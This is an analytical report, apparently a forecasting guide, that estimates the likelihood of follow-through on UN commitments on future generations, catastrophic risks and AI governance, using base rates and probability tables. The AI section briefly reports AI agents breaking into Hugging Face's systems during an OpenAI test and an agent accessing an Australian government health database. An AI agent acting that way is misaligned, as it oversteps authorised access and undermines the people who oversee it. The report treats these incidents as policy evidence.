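**Cases that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.** The three Charter amendments failed under the same ratification rule, and several of the HIV and tuberculosis targets depended on the same donors and clinics. If the outcomes of the 16 numerical targets had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as three independent cases. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero.

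Finally, the probability depends on whether the forecast is for delivery on time or delivery at all. Five of the six bodies had a deadline, and all five eventually started work, which gives 86 per cent after the correction. Only three were ready on time, which gives 57 per cent. Delays can be much longer for treaties. The high seas treaty took more than 13 years from the Rio+20 promise to entry into force, so a forecaster who checked after ten years would have recorded a failure.

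### Votes and American opposition

Most of the 43 promises date from 2000 to 2015, when governments usually adopted declarations by consensus. Consensus has since become less common. In 2024 the General Assembly voted on 95 of its 342 resolutions, or 28 per cent, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*. The United States opposed 54 per cent of those 95 and was never the only country to vote no.

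In 2025 the Assembly voted on 187 of more than 300 resolutions. The United States opposed 170 of those 187, 43 times alone, according to News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026), which relays a Japanese broadcaster's count. The article wrongly says the United States opposed nothing in 2024, so its figures warrant some caution. But the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* shows the same change, with all 41 resolutions from the Assembly's economic committee going to a vote that December.

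Governments still adopt some declarations by consensus. In November 2025 they adopted the Doha declaration on social development and the peacebuilding review without a vote, according to a list of resolutions from the UN General Assembly. In 2026, however, they voted on declarations about migration, cities and pandemics.

Most of these votes are lopsided, and the objections often concern wording that recurs across many texts. The declaration on cities passed by 148 to 2. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) reports that the American delegate objected to its passages on sanctions, climate change and gender. Phillips's *The 2026 drugs 'omnibus' resolution* (2026) reports that the United States forced a vote on a drugs resolution in November 2026 because the text mentioned gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Such votes are weak evidence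 of whether other governments will keep a particular promise.

In one encouraging precedent, the Human Rights Council also started work ahead of its deadline, although the United States and three other countries had voted against creating it. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests deducting only a little from the probability when only a few countries vote against. The deduction should be larger if an objector has to pay, ratify or change its own conduct, or if opposition is broad. Opposition was broad in a November 2026 committee vote on AI governance, which EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports as 79 in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions.

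A draft may also never pass. In December 2025 governments withdrew the annual resolution on humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *Omnibus Humanitarian Text Withdrawn after Decades of General Assembly Consensus*. The base rates above cover only adopted texts, so an estimate for a draft has to be multiplied by its chance of adoption.

### Cash and the review of old mandates

The UN's shortage of cash mostly affects operation. Guterres's proposed budget for 2027 is only 1.2 per cent smaller than the 2026 budget, Global Issues reports, but members may not pay it in full. In June 2026 the Assembly changed a rule that had made the UN return unspent money even when it had never received it (Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026)). The change lets the UN keep more of its cash but does not make members pay their dues.

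The inquiry on the Democratic Republic of the Congo was delayed, and most of the money for the Peacebuilding Fund has not been paid, which shows how large the effect can be. A promise that needs new staff on the regular budget should therefore get a considerably lower probability at the operation level.

UN80, the reform programme that Guterres launched in March 2025, could also end promises that the UN is already carrying out. Under the March 2026 resolution on mandates, he must identify inactive, duplicative or completed mandates by the end of December, and governments will then decide what to do with them. The UN General Assembly exempted mandates that create institutions or set universal norms, unless members agree otherwise. That makes a new body fairly safe, and safer than a recurring report or meeting. The resolution also requires a review clause in every new or renewed mandate, so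 such a clause will soon be even weaker evidence of governments' commitment.

The reform is itself a promise with a poor base rate. The review ordered in 2005 failed, and so did an early attempt by the Human Rights Council to rationalise its own mandates, according to Limon in *It is time for States and other actors*. With 0 successes in 2, the corrected estimate for a thorough clear-out is 25 per cent. The chance may be somewhat higher this time, because only Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution (UN India, 2026) and the lack of cash gives governments a stronger reason to cut. But Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to finish the work.

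### Sizing the correction

The deductions below are judgements, in percentage points, and the evidence behind them is thin.

| Condition | Formal act | Operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lopsided vote, and the objectors need not act | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| Broad opposition, or an objector who must act | 10 to 20 | 15 to 30 |
| Needs new staff on the regular budget | 0 to 5 | 15 to 25 |
| Recurring report or meeting that UN80 could end | 0 | 5 to 10 |

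If leaders promise a new body in a text adopted by 150 votes to 3, the estimate for the formal act falls from 75 to about 70 per cent. If the body needs new staff, the estimate for operation falls from 75 to about 50 per cent. In the worked example, the estimate for effect was a third of the estimate for operation, and the same ratio here gives about 17 per cent.

Simple subtraction works only in the middle of the scale, since an estimate of 10 per cent can't fall by 20 points. It can also count one problem twice. Unpaid American dues are a large part of the cash shortage, so a forecaster who has already subtracted points for missing cash should not subtract more for American opposition to the budget.

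### Writing a forecast that can be scored

"The new body will probably be a success" can't be scored, because it has no deadline, threshold for success or numerical probability. A better forecast would be "There is a 50 per cent chance that UN documents will show that, by 31 December 2029, the body had met twice, filled at least five paid posts and published the first report its mandate requires." The forecaster should also specify how to score awkward cases, such as a merger with another body.

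Forecasters should forecast the formal act, operation and effect separately, and check that the probabilities never rise from one level to the next. A forecast about effect also needs a comparison fixed in advance, such as the trend over the previous five years, so that the forecaster can't choose a flattering one later.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Even twenty forecasts may provide less evidence than they seem to if they all concern UN bodies that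 depend on the same unpaid dues.

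## Estimating follow-through on future-generations and catastrophic-risk pledges

The UN's *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) has 32 numbered paragraphs, and nearly everything a forecaster can score is in the last one. The first ten are guiding principles. In the next 13, leaders pledge to promote peace, gender equality, education, health and similar aims. Eight more describe in general terms how governments and the UN will carry out these pledges. Paragraph 32 is the only one in which leaders name particular things the UN might do, and they use a different verb for each.

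| Promise | Wording | Who has to act last | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | "Take note" of the proposal | The Secretary-General | On hold |
| High-level meeting to review the Declaration | "Decide to convene" | The General Assembly | Due by September 2029 |
| Report on implementation | "Request" | The Secretary-General | Not started in February 2026 |
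| Long-term thinking inside the UN | "Fostering an organizational culture" | UN bodies | Network of contacts planned |
| National policies | "We will implement, institutionalize and monitor" | Each government | Scattered examples |

Leaders decided only to hold the meeting "during" the Assembly's 83rd session, which ends in September 2029, so it could take place after 2028, the year usually given.

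The national commitments use strong verbs but are vague about what governments will do. Governments promise to carry out their pledges by using foresight, "strengthening" their accounting and taking a "whole-of-government approach", but they attach no numbers or dates to any of this. The sentence on forward-looking impact assessments comes closest to being checkable, since an assessor could look for new laws that require them.

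### The envoy who was weeks away

Leaders took note of the proposal for an envoy, neither approving nor rejecting it. António Guterres seemed ready to go ahead anyway. His policy chief, Guy Ryder, announced at a Hamburg conference on 7 October 2024, two weeks after the summit, that there would be an envoy, according to the World Federalist Movement's *One big step closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations*. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) quotes Ryder as expecting the appointment "in the coming weeks".

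Supporters began to discuss possible envoys. The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) described the UN as "moving fast". In *Coming soon*, a United Nations University blog post, Day called foresight "a notoriously difficult exercise" and then advised the incoming envoy on how to succeed "from day one".

Guterres did not appoint an envoy. His request for money to carry out the Pact in 2025 included nothing for the post. Tilbury reports that in June 2025 the governments' budget committee declined to fund it. His staff finished the terms of reference and a budget proposal by July, but the proposed UN budget for 2026 left the post out. IISD reported that Guterres then proposed cutting that budget to 15.1 per cent below the 2025 level.

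In September 2025 more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals signed an open letter calling for an appointment that year. The School of International Futures (SOIF), which campaigns for the post, says philanthropic money is available to pay for it. If so, lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Creating a senior post while abolishing thousands of others would probably have been awkward, whoever paid for it.

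The choice of verb may also have mattered. In 2024 the Assembly called for a special envoy to combat Islamophobia. Guterres gave that job to an official who already led another UN office, and his staff asked the Assembly for $871,200 for 2025, according to a UN meeting summary. He could have combined posts in the same way for a future-generations envoy, but he had no similar instruction from governments to cite. The comparison is only suggestive, because the governments that wanted the Islamophobia envoy may have pushed harder.

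An observer in November 2024 could reasonably have put the chance of an appointment by the end of 2025 at 90 per cent. No appointment was made by then, so that forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. An official's announcement of a coming appointment is good evidence of intention, but it is not a formal act.

The decision will now probably fall to the next Secretary-General, who is due to take office on 1 January 2027 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*, 2026). As of 4 December, the Security Council had not agreed on any of the eight candidates (Arab News, *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal ballot with 11 votes for and 4 against (Enikos, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026), but any permanent member can block her. Another contender, María Fernanda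 Espinosa, has publicly urged leaders to pursue the Pact, in a statement that opens the Stimson Center's 2026 report. Her statement is mildly encouraging, though supporting the Pact does not commit her to appointing an envoy.

### A completed milestone and an empty post

The UN's public tracker lists one milestone for the envoy, due by 31 July 2025, and marks it "Completed". The milestone in the UN's *Paragraph 32(a)* was to have the terms of reference and budget "ready for consideration when relevant". Officials prepared both, but they explain on the same page that the appointment is "temporarily on hold" until governments take further decisions.

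In February 2026 the UN's *Paragraph 32(c)* marked the implementation report's first milestone, collecting material from UN bodies, as "Not started", with a deadline at the end of March. The Secretary-General will still almost certainly deliver the report, because the Assembly requested it.

Anyone comparing the two labels would therefore rank these promises in the wrong order. A milestone is a preparatory step that officials choose for themselves, so completing it shows that they did their work but is much weaker evidence that the promise will be kept. The explanation of what happens next is more useful than the label.

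### What has moved

Some less visible work has continued. Guterres's office was to set up a network of "focal points", staff in each UN body who would promote long-term thinking. The UN's *Paragraph 31* gave a deadline of 30 June 2026 and planned a first meeting in the first quarter of that year. In August Tilbury still called the network "incoming", so it was probably late.

Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations, a coalition of governments that presses for the Declaration to be carried out. IISD (2026) reports that when the Assembly took stock of the Pact on 14 July 2026, a group of governments gave examples of how countries were using the Declaration. Most other promises in this area have no such coalition pressing for them to be kept.

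The largest step outside the UN came from the European Commission, which adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presented it as the EU's contribution to the Pact. According to Tilbury, the Commission will use foresight and impact assessments more widely, and its standard rules for preparing laws will include its "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people. The Commission also plans an index to measure fairness between generations. A progress report is due in early 2028, in time for the UN review.

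This is a clear formal act, and the new rules could soon count as operation. It is weaker evidence that the Declaration had an effect, because Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, assigned a commissioner to intergenerational fairness on 17 September 2024, five days before leaders adopted the Declaration. Much of the strategy also concerns jobs, housing and education for people already alive, whereas the Declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist. In the Pact, leaders recognised that young people are "distinct" from future generations.

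SOIF claims more broadly that the Declaration has "catalysed action in more than 100 countries". Its examples include a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate and a Dutch test of how policies affect different generations. But SOIF also says the Declaration recognised a wave of experiments already under way, so some of this activity would have happened anyway.

Wales shows how hard the national commitments are to carry out even with a law behind them. Since 2015 Welsh public bodies have had a legal duty to consider future generations, and a commissioner oversees them. In UNU-CPR's podcast *Episode 16* (1 December 2026), the current commissioner, Derek Walker, discusses why the results are mixed after eleven years and warns that many similar institutions elsewhere are under threat. Governments that have only pledged to think further ahead will probably do less well than Wales.

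### Catastrophic risks in the Pact

The Declaration does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "existential". Leaders are more direct in the second paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), where they write that "we are confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks", but the Pact's promises about those risks are much more cautious.

**Nuclear war.** Leaders recommitted to the total elimination of nuclear weapons and promised to "take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war". Guterres called this the first agreed multilateral support for nuclear disarmament in more than a decade, according to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future*. It goes further than the 2005 agreement, in which leaders left the subject out. But the pledge sets no date or numerical target and starts no new negotiation, and New START, the last treaty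 limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Leaders decided to "identify, examine and develop effective measures, including possible legally binding measures" against biological weapons. The convention that bans these weapons has no system for checking compliance. Negotiators spent years working on one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Because the pledge mentions only "possible" legally binding measures, governments could again stop without agreeing on a binding system.

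**Complex global shocks** are events, such as pandemics, that severely disrupt a large share of countries and several sectors at once. Guterres had wanted an Emergency Platform for them, which a UN policy brief described as a set of protocols the UN could activate when needed, rather than a standing body. The proposal still worried some governments. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, written before the summit, warned that an agreement would leave open who could activate a platform and who would pay for it.

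The platform does not appear in the final text of Action 54. Leaders requested that the Secretary-General "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with governments. "Request" is normally one of the strongest verbs in a UN text, but here leaders requested only consideration, so he could comply without changing anything. Guterres nevertheless told the summit that the Pact included measures "to mount an immediate and co-ordinated response to complex shocks".

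By January 2026 the tracker showed two completed milestones for this promise, an internal task team and a short paper. According to the UN's *Action 54(a)*, consultations with governments were due in late 2025. In 2026 a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies of energy, food and fertiliser. The crisis looks much like a complex global shock, although leaders had specified that an armed conflict does not count as one by itself. Governments had apparently not agreed on any new procedure before the crisis began.

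The closest precedent is the proposal for a High Commissioner for Future Generations, which negotiators in 2012 reduced to an invitation to write a report. That report led to no new office. The 2005 promises to create new bodies were kept, but they are a much weaker precedent because leaders had decided at the time that the bodies should exist. For funding, the 2023 pandemic declaration is a useful precedent, since leaders acknowledged a large gap and filled none of it.

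Supporters of the Pact also seem to expect little follow-through on its catastrophic-risk pledges. The Stimson Center chose ten "flagship" commitments for 2028, based partly on their momentum and political support. The list includes hunger, youth participation and Security Council reform, but none of the actions on nuclear weapons, biological weapons or global shocks.

### Why these pledges are harder to keep

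People who do not exist yet cannot vote, lobby or complain, so a government that neglects them faces no immediate political consequences. This applies fully to the Declaration but only partly to catastrophic risk, because a nuclear war or a severe pandemic would kill people who are alive today. HIV patients could campaign for treatment because they knew they needed it, but nobody knows in advance who would survive because of a better emergency protocol.

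Such pledges also produce almost no data on success, because even many years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of whether a promise had worked. There is little evidence on the institutions themselves, and UNU-CPR's *Future generations* describes the practical mechanisms for long-term governance as "underexplored".

Political attention to a risk tends to follow a disaster. Within a year of the Indian Ocean tsunami, leaders promised a worldwide early-warning system, and they held their first high-level meeting on pandemics after COVID-19. A new disaster can make a stalled promise much more likely to be kept, but it also shifts money towards the kind of event that has just happened. An unprecedented risk gets no such push until the first disaster has already occurred.

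### The case for cheap steps

Supporters of the agenda reply that small institutional steps require little now and may matter a great deal later. United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that an envoy could push the UN80 reforms beyond short-term fixes. Another United Nations University article proposes asking whether each existing UN mandate prepares the organisation for global risks over the next several decades, which would add a question to a review already under way.

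The arithmetic behind this view is strong. An office that costs $1 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten million. Past cases also offer some support. The treaty on the high seas grew out of a cautious compromise in 2012, and Germany's constitutional clause on future generations had its most important use after 26 years.

But the same calculation would justify almost any office set up to reduce risk, including one that achieves nothing. It does not help in choosing between an envoy, a laboratory network and a stockpile, and nobody can measure a change of one in ten million. Governments may also treat appointing an envoy as a substitute for more expensive preparations.

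The argument is most convincing for steps that would give someone a specific task. UNA-UK describes an earlier proposal for a Futures Lab that would regularly report on catastrophic risks, but the Declaration includes no such report. The cheap steps look worth funding even though they are unlikely to succeed, but planners should not count on them for protection.

### Estimates as of 5 December 2026

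The estimates below are judgements that start from the base rates above. They all cover the period up to the end of the General Assembly's 83rd session in September 2029. "Effect" means there will be good reason to think the promise made a difference outside the UN.

| Promise | Formal act | Operation | Effect | Sign to watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special Envoy | 35% | 20% | 4% | The new Secretary-General's first senior appointments |
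| Implementation report | 95% | 75% | 5% | A request to governments for information |
| High-level meeting | 93% | 85% | 8% | A resolution on its format by mid-2028 |
| Focal-point network | 85% | 50% | 3% | A published list of members or guidance |
| National policies in ten countries | Not needed | 25% | 8% | Laws or budget rules that cite the Declaration |
| Approaches to global shocks | 80% | 20% | 3% | A written proposal to governments |
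| New measures on biological weapons | 15% | 2% | 1% | A mandate to negotiate |
| New limits on nuclear arsenals | 10% | 5% | Under 1% | Talks between at least two nuclear states |

For the envoy, the formal act is an appointment, even if the title is added to an existing job. The envoy counts as operating after serving for a year with at least two paid staff. None of the past promises in the combined count was to appoint someone, so the best reference class is the two earlier proposals for a UN office for future generations, the High Commissioner and the envoy of 2013. Both failed, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an appointment after the correction. The estimate is somewhat higher because the terms of reference are ready, donors are apparently willing to pay and a new Secretary-General can reconsider. It would be higher still if leaders had requested an appointment.

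The corrected base rate for reports, reviews and meetings is 71 per cent. That is too low for a single report and a single meeting, because the only failure in the class was the review of old mandates, which required governments to make hundreds of difficult decisions. The report counts as operational if it describes what at least 20 named governments have done, and the meeting counts if governments discuss that report there. A joint session with the review of the Pact also counts, because the UN may want to combine the meeting and the review to save money.

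The estimate for national policies is the chance that at least ten governments will adopt a law, a permanent office or a compulsory impact test that cites the Declaration. Ten is a low threshold because the UN has 193 members. The chance that most governments will do this by 2029 is probably below 2 per cent.

For global shocks, the formal act is putting written approaches to governments. The pledge counts as operating only if the UN has published a procedure and used or rehearsed it. The Secretary-General could produce one without a vote, but the governments that removed the Emergency Platform from the text would probably object to anything like it. Another severe shock could change their minds and would justify raising the 20 per cent estimate to perhaps 35.

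For weapons, the formal act is complete when states open talks on binding biological measures, or when at least two nuclear states sign new nuclear limits. In both cases, operation means an agreement is in force. The usual base rate for treaties is misleading here because most treaties in that class were already under negotiation when leaders endorsed them. If nuclear states agree on new limits, their own security interests will almost certainly explain the agreement better than the Pact does.

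## Estimating follow-through on UN commitments on AI

Leaders at the Summit of the Future only took note of a proposed envoy for future generations. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same day, they used firmer wording and decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Both now exist, and the panel has published a report and a shorter brief. Promises that would restrict what governments or companies do with AI are much less likely to be carried out, mainly because the United States opposes global rules.

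### From the Compact to a working panel

The General Assembly took eleven months to settle the design of the two bodies, adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), creates a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one report a year, plus "thematic briefs" on subjects they think need them. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI.

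In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) praised the resolution as a substantive step at a time when consensus was elusive. The consensus lasted less than six months. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the 40 people António Guterres had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

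The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has members from 37 countries, according to Mila, a Montreal research institute. The panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

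The co-chairs presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, according to the United Nations (2026). The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

This was not especially fast by UN standards. The table gives the number of months after each promise.

| Body | Year of promise | Founding decision | First meeting |
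| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peacebuilding Commission | 2005 | 3 months | 9 months |
| Human Rights Council | 2005 | 6 months | 9 months |
| High-Level Political Forum | 2012 | 13 months | 15 months |
| AI panel | 2024 | 11 months | 17 months |
| AI dialogue | 2024 | 11 months | 21 months |

Governments therefore took about twice as long to get the AI panel to its first meeting as they had with the two bodies promised in 2005, although AI was changing much faster than peacebuilding or human rights. The panel then worked quickly and finished its first report in four months.

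The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was even quicker with its first brief, which assessed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the platform's systems during a test that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran between May and July 2026. The panel published the brief on 21 September, about two months after the breach ended. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's summary of the brief, concludes that stopping this incident does not ensure that people can reliably control AI agents.

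### Money, staff and missing rules

The panel has met, published and presented its findings as its mandate requires, so it counts as operating. It is less clear how long it can continue, because governments gave it no budget of its own. In the resolution, they asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. They also required that these contributions be made public, which is a useful protection because some of the most likely donors have a stake in AI.

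Staffing is also improvised. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments did not want the UN's digital office to serve as the secretariat, partly because UN bodies compete for mandates and donors. They asked for support from across the UN system instead. The digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with members from UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency. That office received six of the 16 regular-budget posts requested for it.

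Governments also set no procedure for deciding the panel's rules. In his article, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the resolution vague and attributes this to political expediency. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a text without them. The missing procedure has not stopped the panel from working so far, but it will matter more when members disagree about a finding or someone challenges a member's independence.

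### A panel that governments cannot edit

The AI panel is the same kind of body as the UN's scientific panels on climate change and biodiversity, but governments have much less control over it.

| | Climate and biodiversity panels | AI panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role of governments in choosing questions | They help define them | None after setting the mandate |
| Who approves the summary for policymakers | Governments | The experts |
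| Length of a reporting cycle | Six to seven years for climate, three for biodiversity | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who decides the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | Not specified |

Developing countries wanted a modest role for governments in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed giving governments any influence, and largely got their way. The Secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work either, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings.

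This makes the panel faster and probably franker. If governments had needed to approve the September brief line by line, it very likely would not have appeared within two months, and the United States might have objected to criticism of an American company. But governments can also dismiss the AI panel's findings more easily than those in a climate summary, which they have accepted sentence by sentence.

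Government approval brings less benefit than it used to. The United States had a role in approving the summaries of the climate and biodiversity panels, but its withdrawal order of January 2026 still covered both. For AI, speed is probably more important than government approval, particularly because the thematic briefs would be of little use years after the incidents they describe. The drawback is that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

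Independence from companies is harder to secure than independence from governments. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution does not specify which interests should disqualify someone or who should decide. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

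In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (September 2026), Ahmed reported close ties between the panel and donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. These ties don't show that any finding is wrong, and the panel's first brief was unflattering to OpenAI. But people can have a financial or intellectual interest in which risks receive attention, as well as in protecting a company. The panel could answer some of this criticism, without waiting for governments, by adopting and publishing a policy on when members must recuse themselves.

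### What would count as an effect

The panel does not make policy recommendations, because the co-chairs wanted to keep its work from becoming politicised. Any effect it has will therefore depend on what others decide to do. The clearest example would be a government or regulator adopting a rule it had not been planning, citing the panel's findings as the reason, and enforcing it. A company changing how it tests agents because of the September brief would also count.

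Citations in speeches would not be enough to show that the panel had an effect. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most of that increase would surely have happened without the panel, because AI and its failures were in the news everywhere. The breach at Hugging Face makes it especially hard to attribute policy changes to the panel. A government that tightened its rules afterwards might have been reacting to the breach, to the panel's account of it, or to both.

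Governments can also get much the same advice from the International AI Safety Report, which some 30 governments supported after the 2023 AI summit in Britain. Bengio has chaired it since before the UN panel existed. The panel probably adds the most in countries that had no part in that work and have few experts of their own.

There is less reason to expect an effect from the dialogue than from the panel. Its co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. In Geneva, Guterres named safety, "red lines", capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD, but no government had to act on them. In that respect the dialogue resembles the High-Level Political Forum, which has little influence even though governments attend it regularly.

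The second dialogue has a more specific task. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, as an input to the review of the Compact. At that review, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, governments "may" decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. A body that has to deliver something to a scheduled meeting has a better chance of influencing it, as the working group on the high seas did. But that group had to recommend for or against a treaty, whereas "common understandings" could be a list of topics everyone already considers important.

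### What governments want

France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, a US company, had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics.

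The invited speakers wanted more international action than several of the governments did. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for rapid incident reporting and common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways to verify commitments. Bengio went furthest, calling for governments to license the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

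The French foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language service, he added that fast progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador called for more cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. Russia accepted that people should control AI but wanted each state to decide how, and insisted that any international talks be held between governments and proceed by consensus. Britain stressed the safety and openness of AI companies.

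The American position has changed a great deal since March 2024, when the United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China can voice support for UN rules more easily while the United States is certain to oppose them, so that support is only moderate evidence of what China would accept in a binding text.

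Other governments are divided too. The committee vote on AI governance in November 2026 was close, whereas only two countries had voted against appointing the panel's members nine months earlier.

### The arrangement between Washington and Beijing

The United States is willing to make narrower arrangements with China directly. After a summit in Washington, the two governments published almost identical statements on 25 and 26 September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments said they had "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "agreed to establish" a channel for AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government could use the channel to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, but he still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes'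 *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the agreement of November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because a human who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would count as "involved". China's published account mentions keeping AI under human control but gives no specific mechanism.

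Hotlines have a mixed history. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working by the end of August. The United States and China set up a military telephone link in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) is right to emphasise regular contact, because a channel that officials have never used for routine matters is unlikely to work well in an emergency.

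A government has to learn about an incident before it can report it through an AI channel, and it may depend on a private company for that information. Warning a competitor about a dangerous model also reveals something about that model. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a US-China rivalry that includes American accusations of AI theft, so officials on both sides will be tempted to wait until an incident is public.

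### Matching the proposals to precedents

**Incident reporting** for all countries most resembles the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, whose 2012 deadline most countries missed. Reporting is easier for AI in one way. A small number of companies in a few countries build the most advanced systems, so laws in those countries would cover much of the problem. For the same reason, a reporting system without the United States or China would miss most of the incidents that matter.

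A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would probably attract wide support, because the 1972 convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method. But the promise would be shallow, because nearly every government could keep it without changing anything, and the convention would still lack a system for checking compliance. The promise would be deeper if governments also agreed to require companies to test their models for this danger and let outsiders see the results.

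The 2024 American resolution has a similar weakness. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law, but it names no such system and assigns nobody to identify one. "Red lines" are easy to agree on when each government can decide for itself where they are. Agreement is harder when negotiators have to settle a disputed definition that courts would then apply, as with the unfinished terrorism convention.

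The usual base rate is too high for an AI treaty, as it was for the weapons pledges, because negotiations have not begun. The closest precedent is the high seas treaty, which took more than 13 years from promise to entry into force. An AI treaty would face more opposition, and from a more important government, the United States. Supporters could go ahead without it, but the treaty would then not bind the country where many of the leading companies are based.

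### Estimates as of 5 December 2026

Like the estimates for the Declaration on Future Generations, these are judgements and run to the end of September 2029. Counting the panel and the dialogue as new evidence would raise the record for new UN bodies from 5 of 6 to 7 of 8, at the levels of both formal act and operation, and the corrected estimate from 75 to 80 per cent. But both came from the same resolution, so together they provide little more evidence than one case.

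| Commitment | Formal act | Operation | Effect | Sign to watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second dialogue and annual report, by July 2027 | 93% | 88% | 5% | A published programme by April 2027 |
| Panel continues after its first term | 80% | 65% | 15% | The Compact review's decision on renewal |
| "Common understandings" for the Compact review | 45% | 12% | 3% | Whether the United States takes part in the consultations |
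| US–China incident channel | 70% | 35% | 10% | Named contact points or a joint exercise |
| UN incident reporting | 35% | 8% | 3% | A shared definition of an incident |
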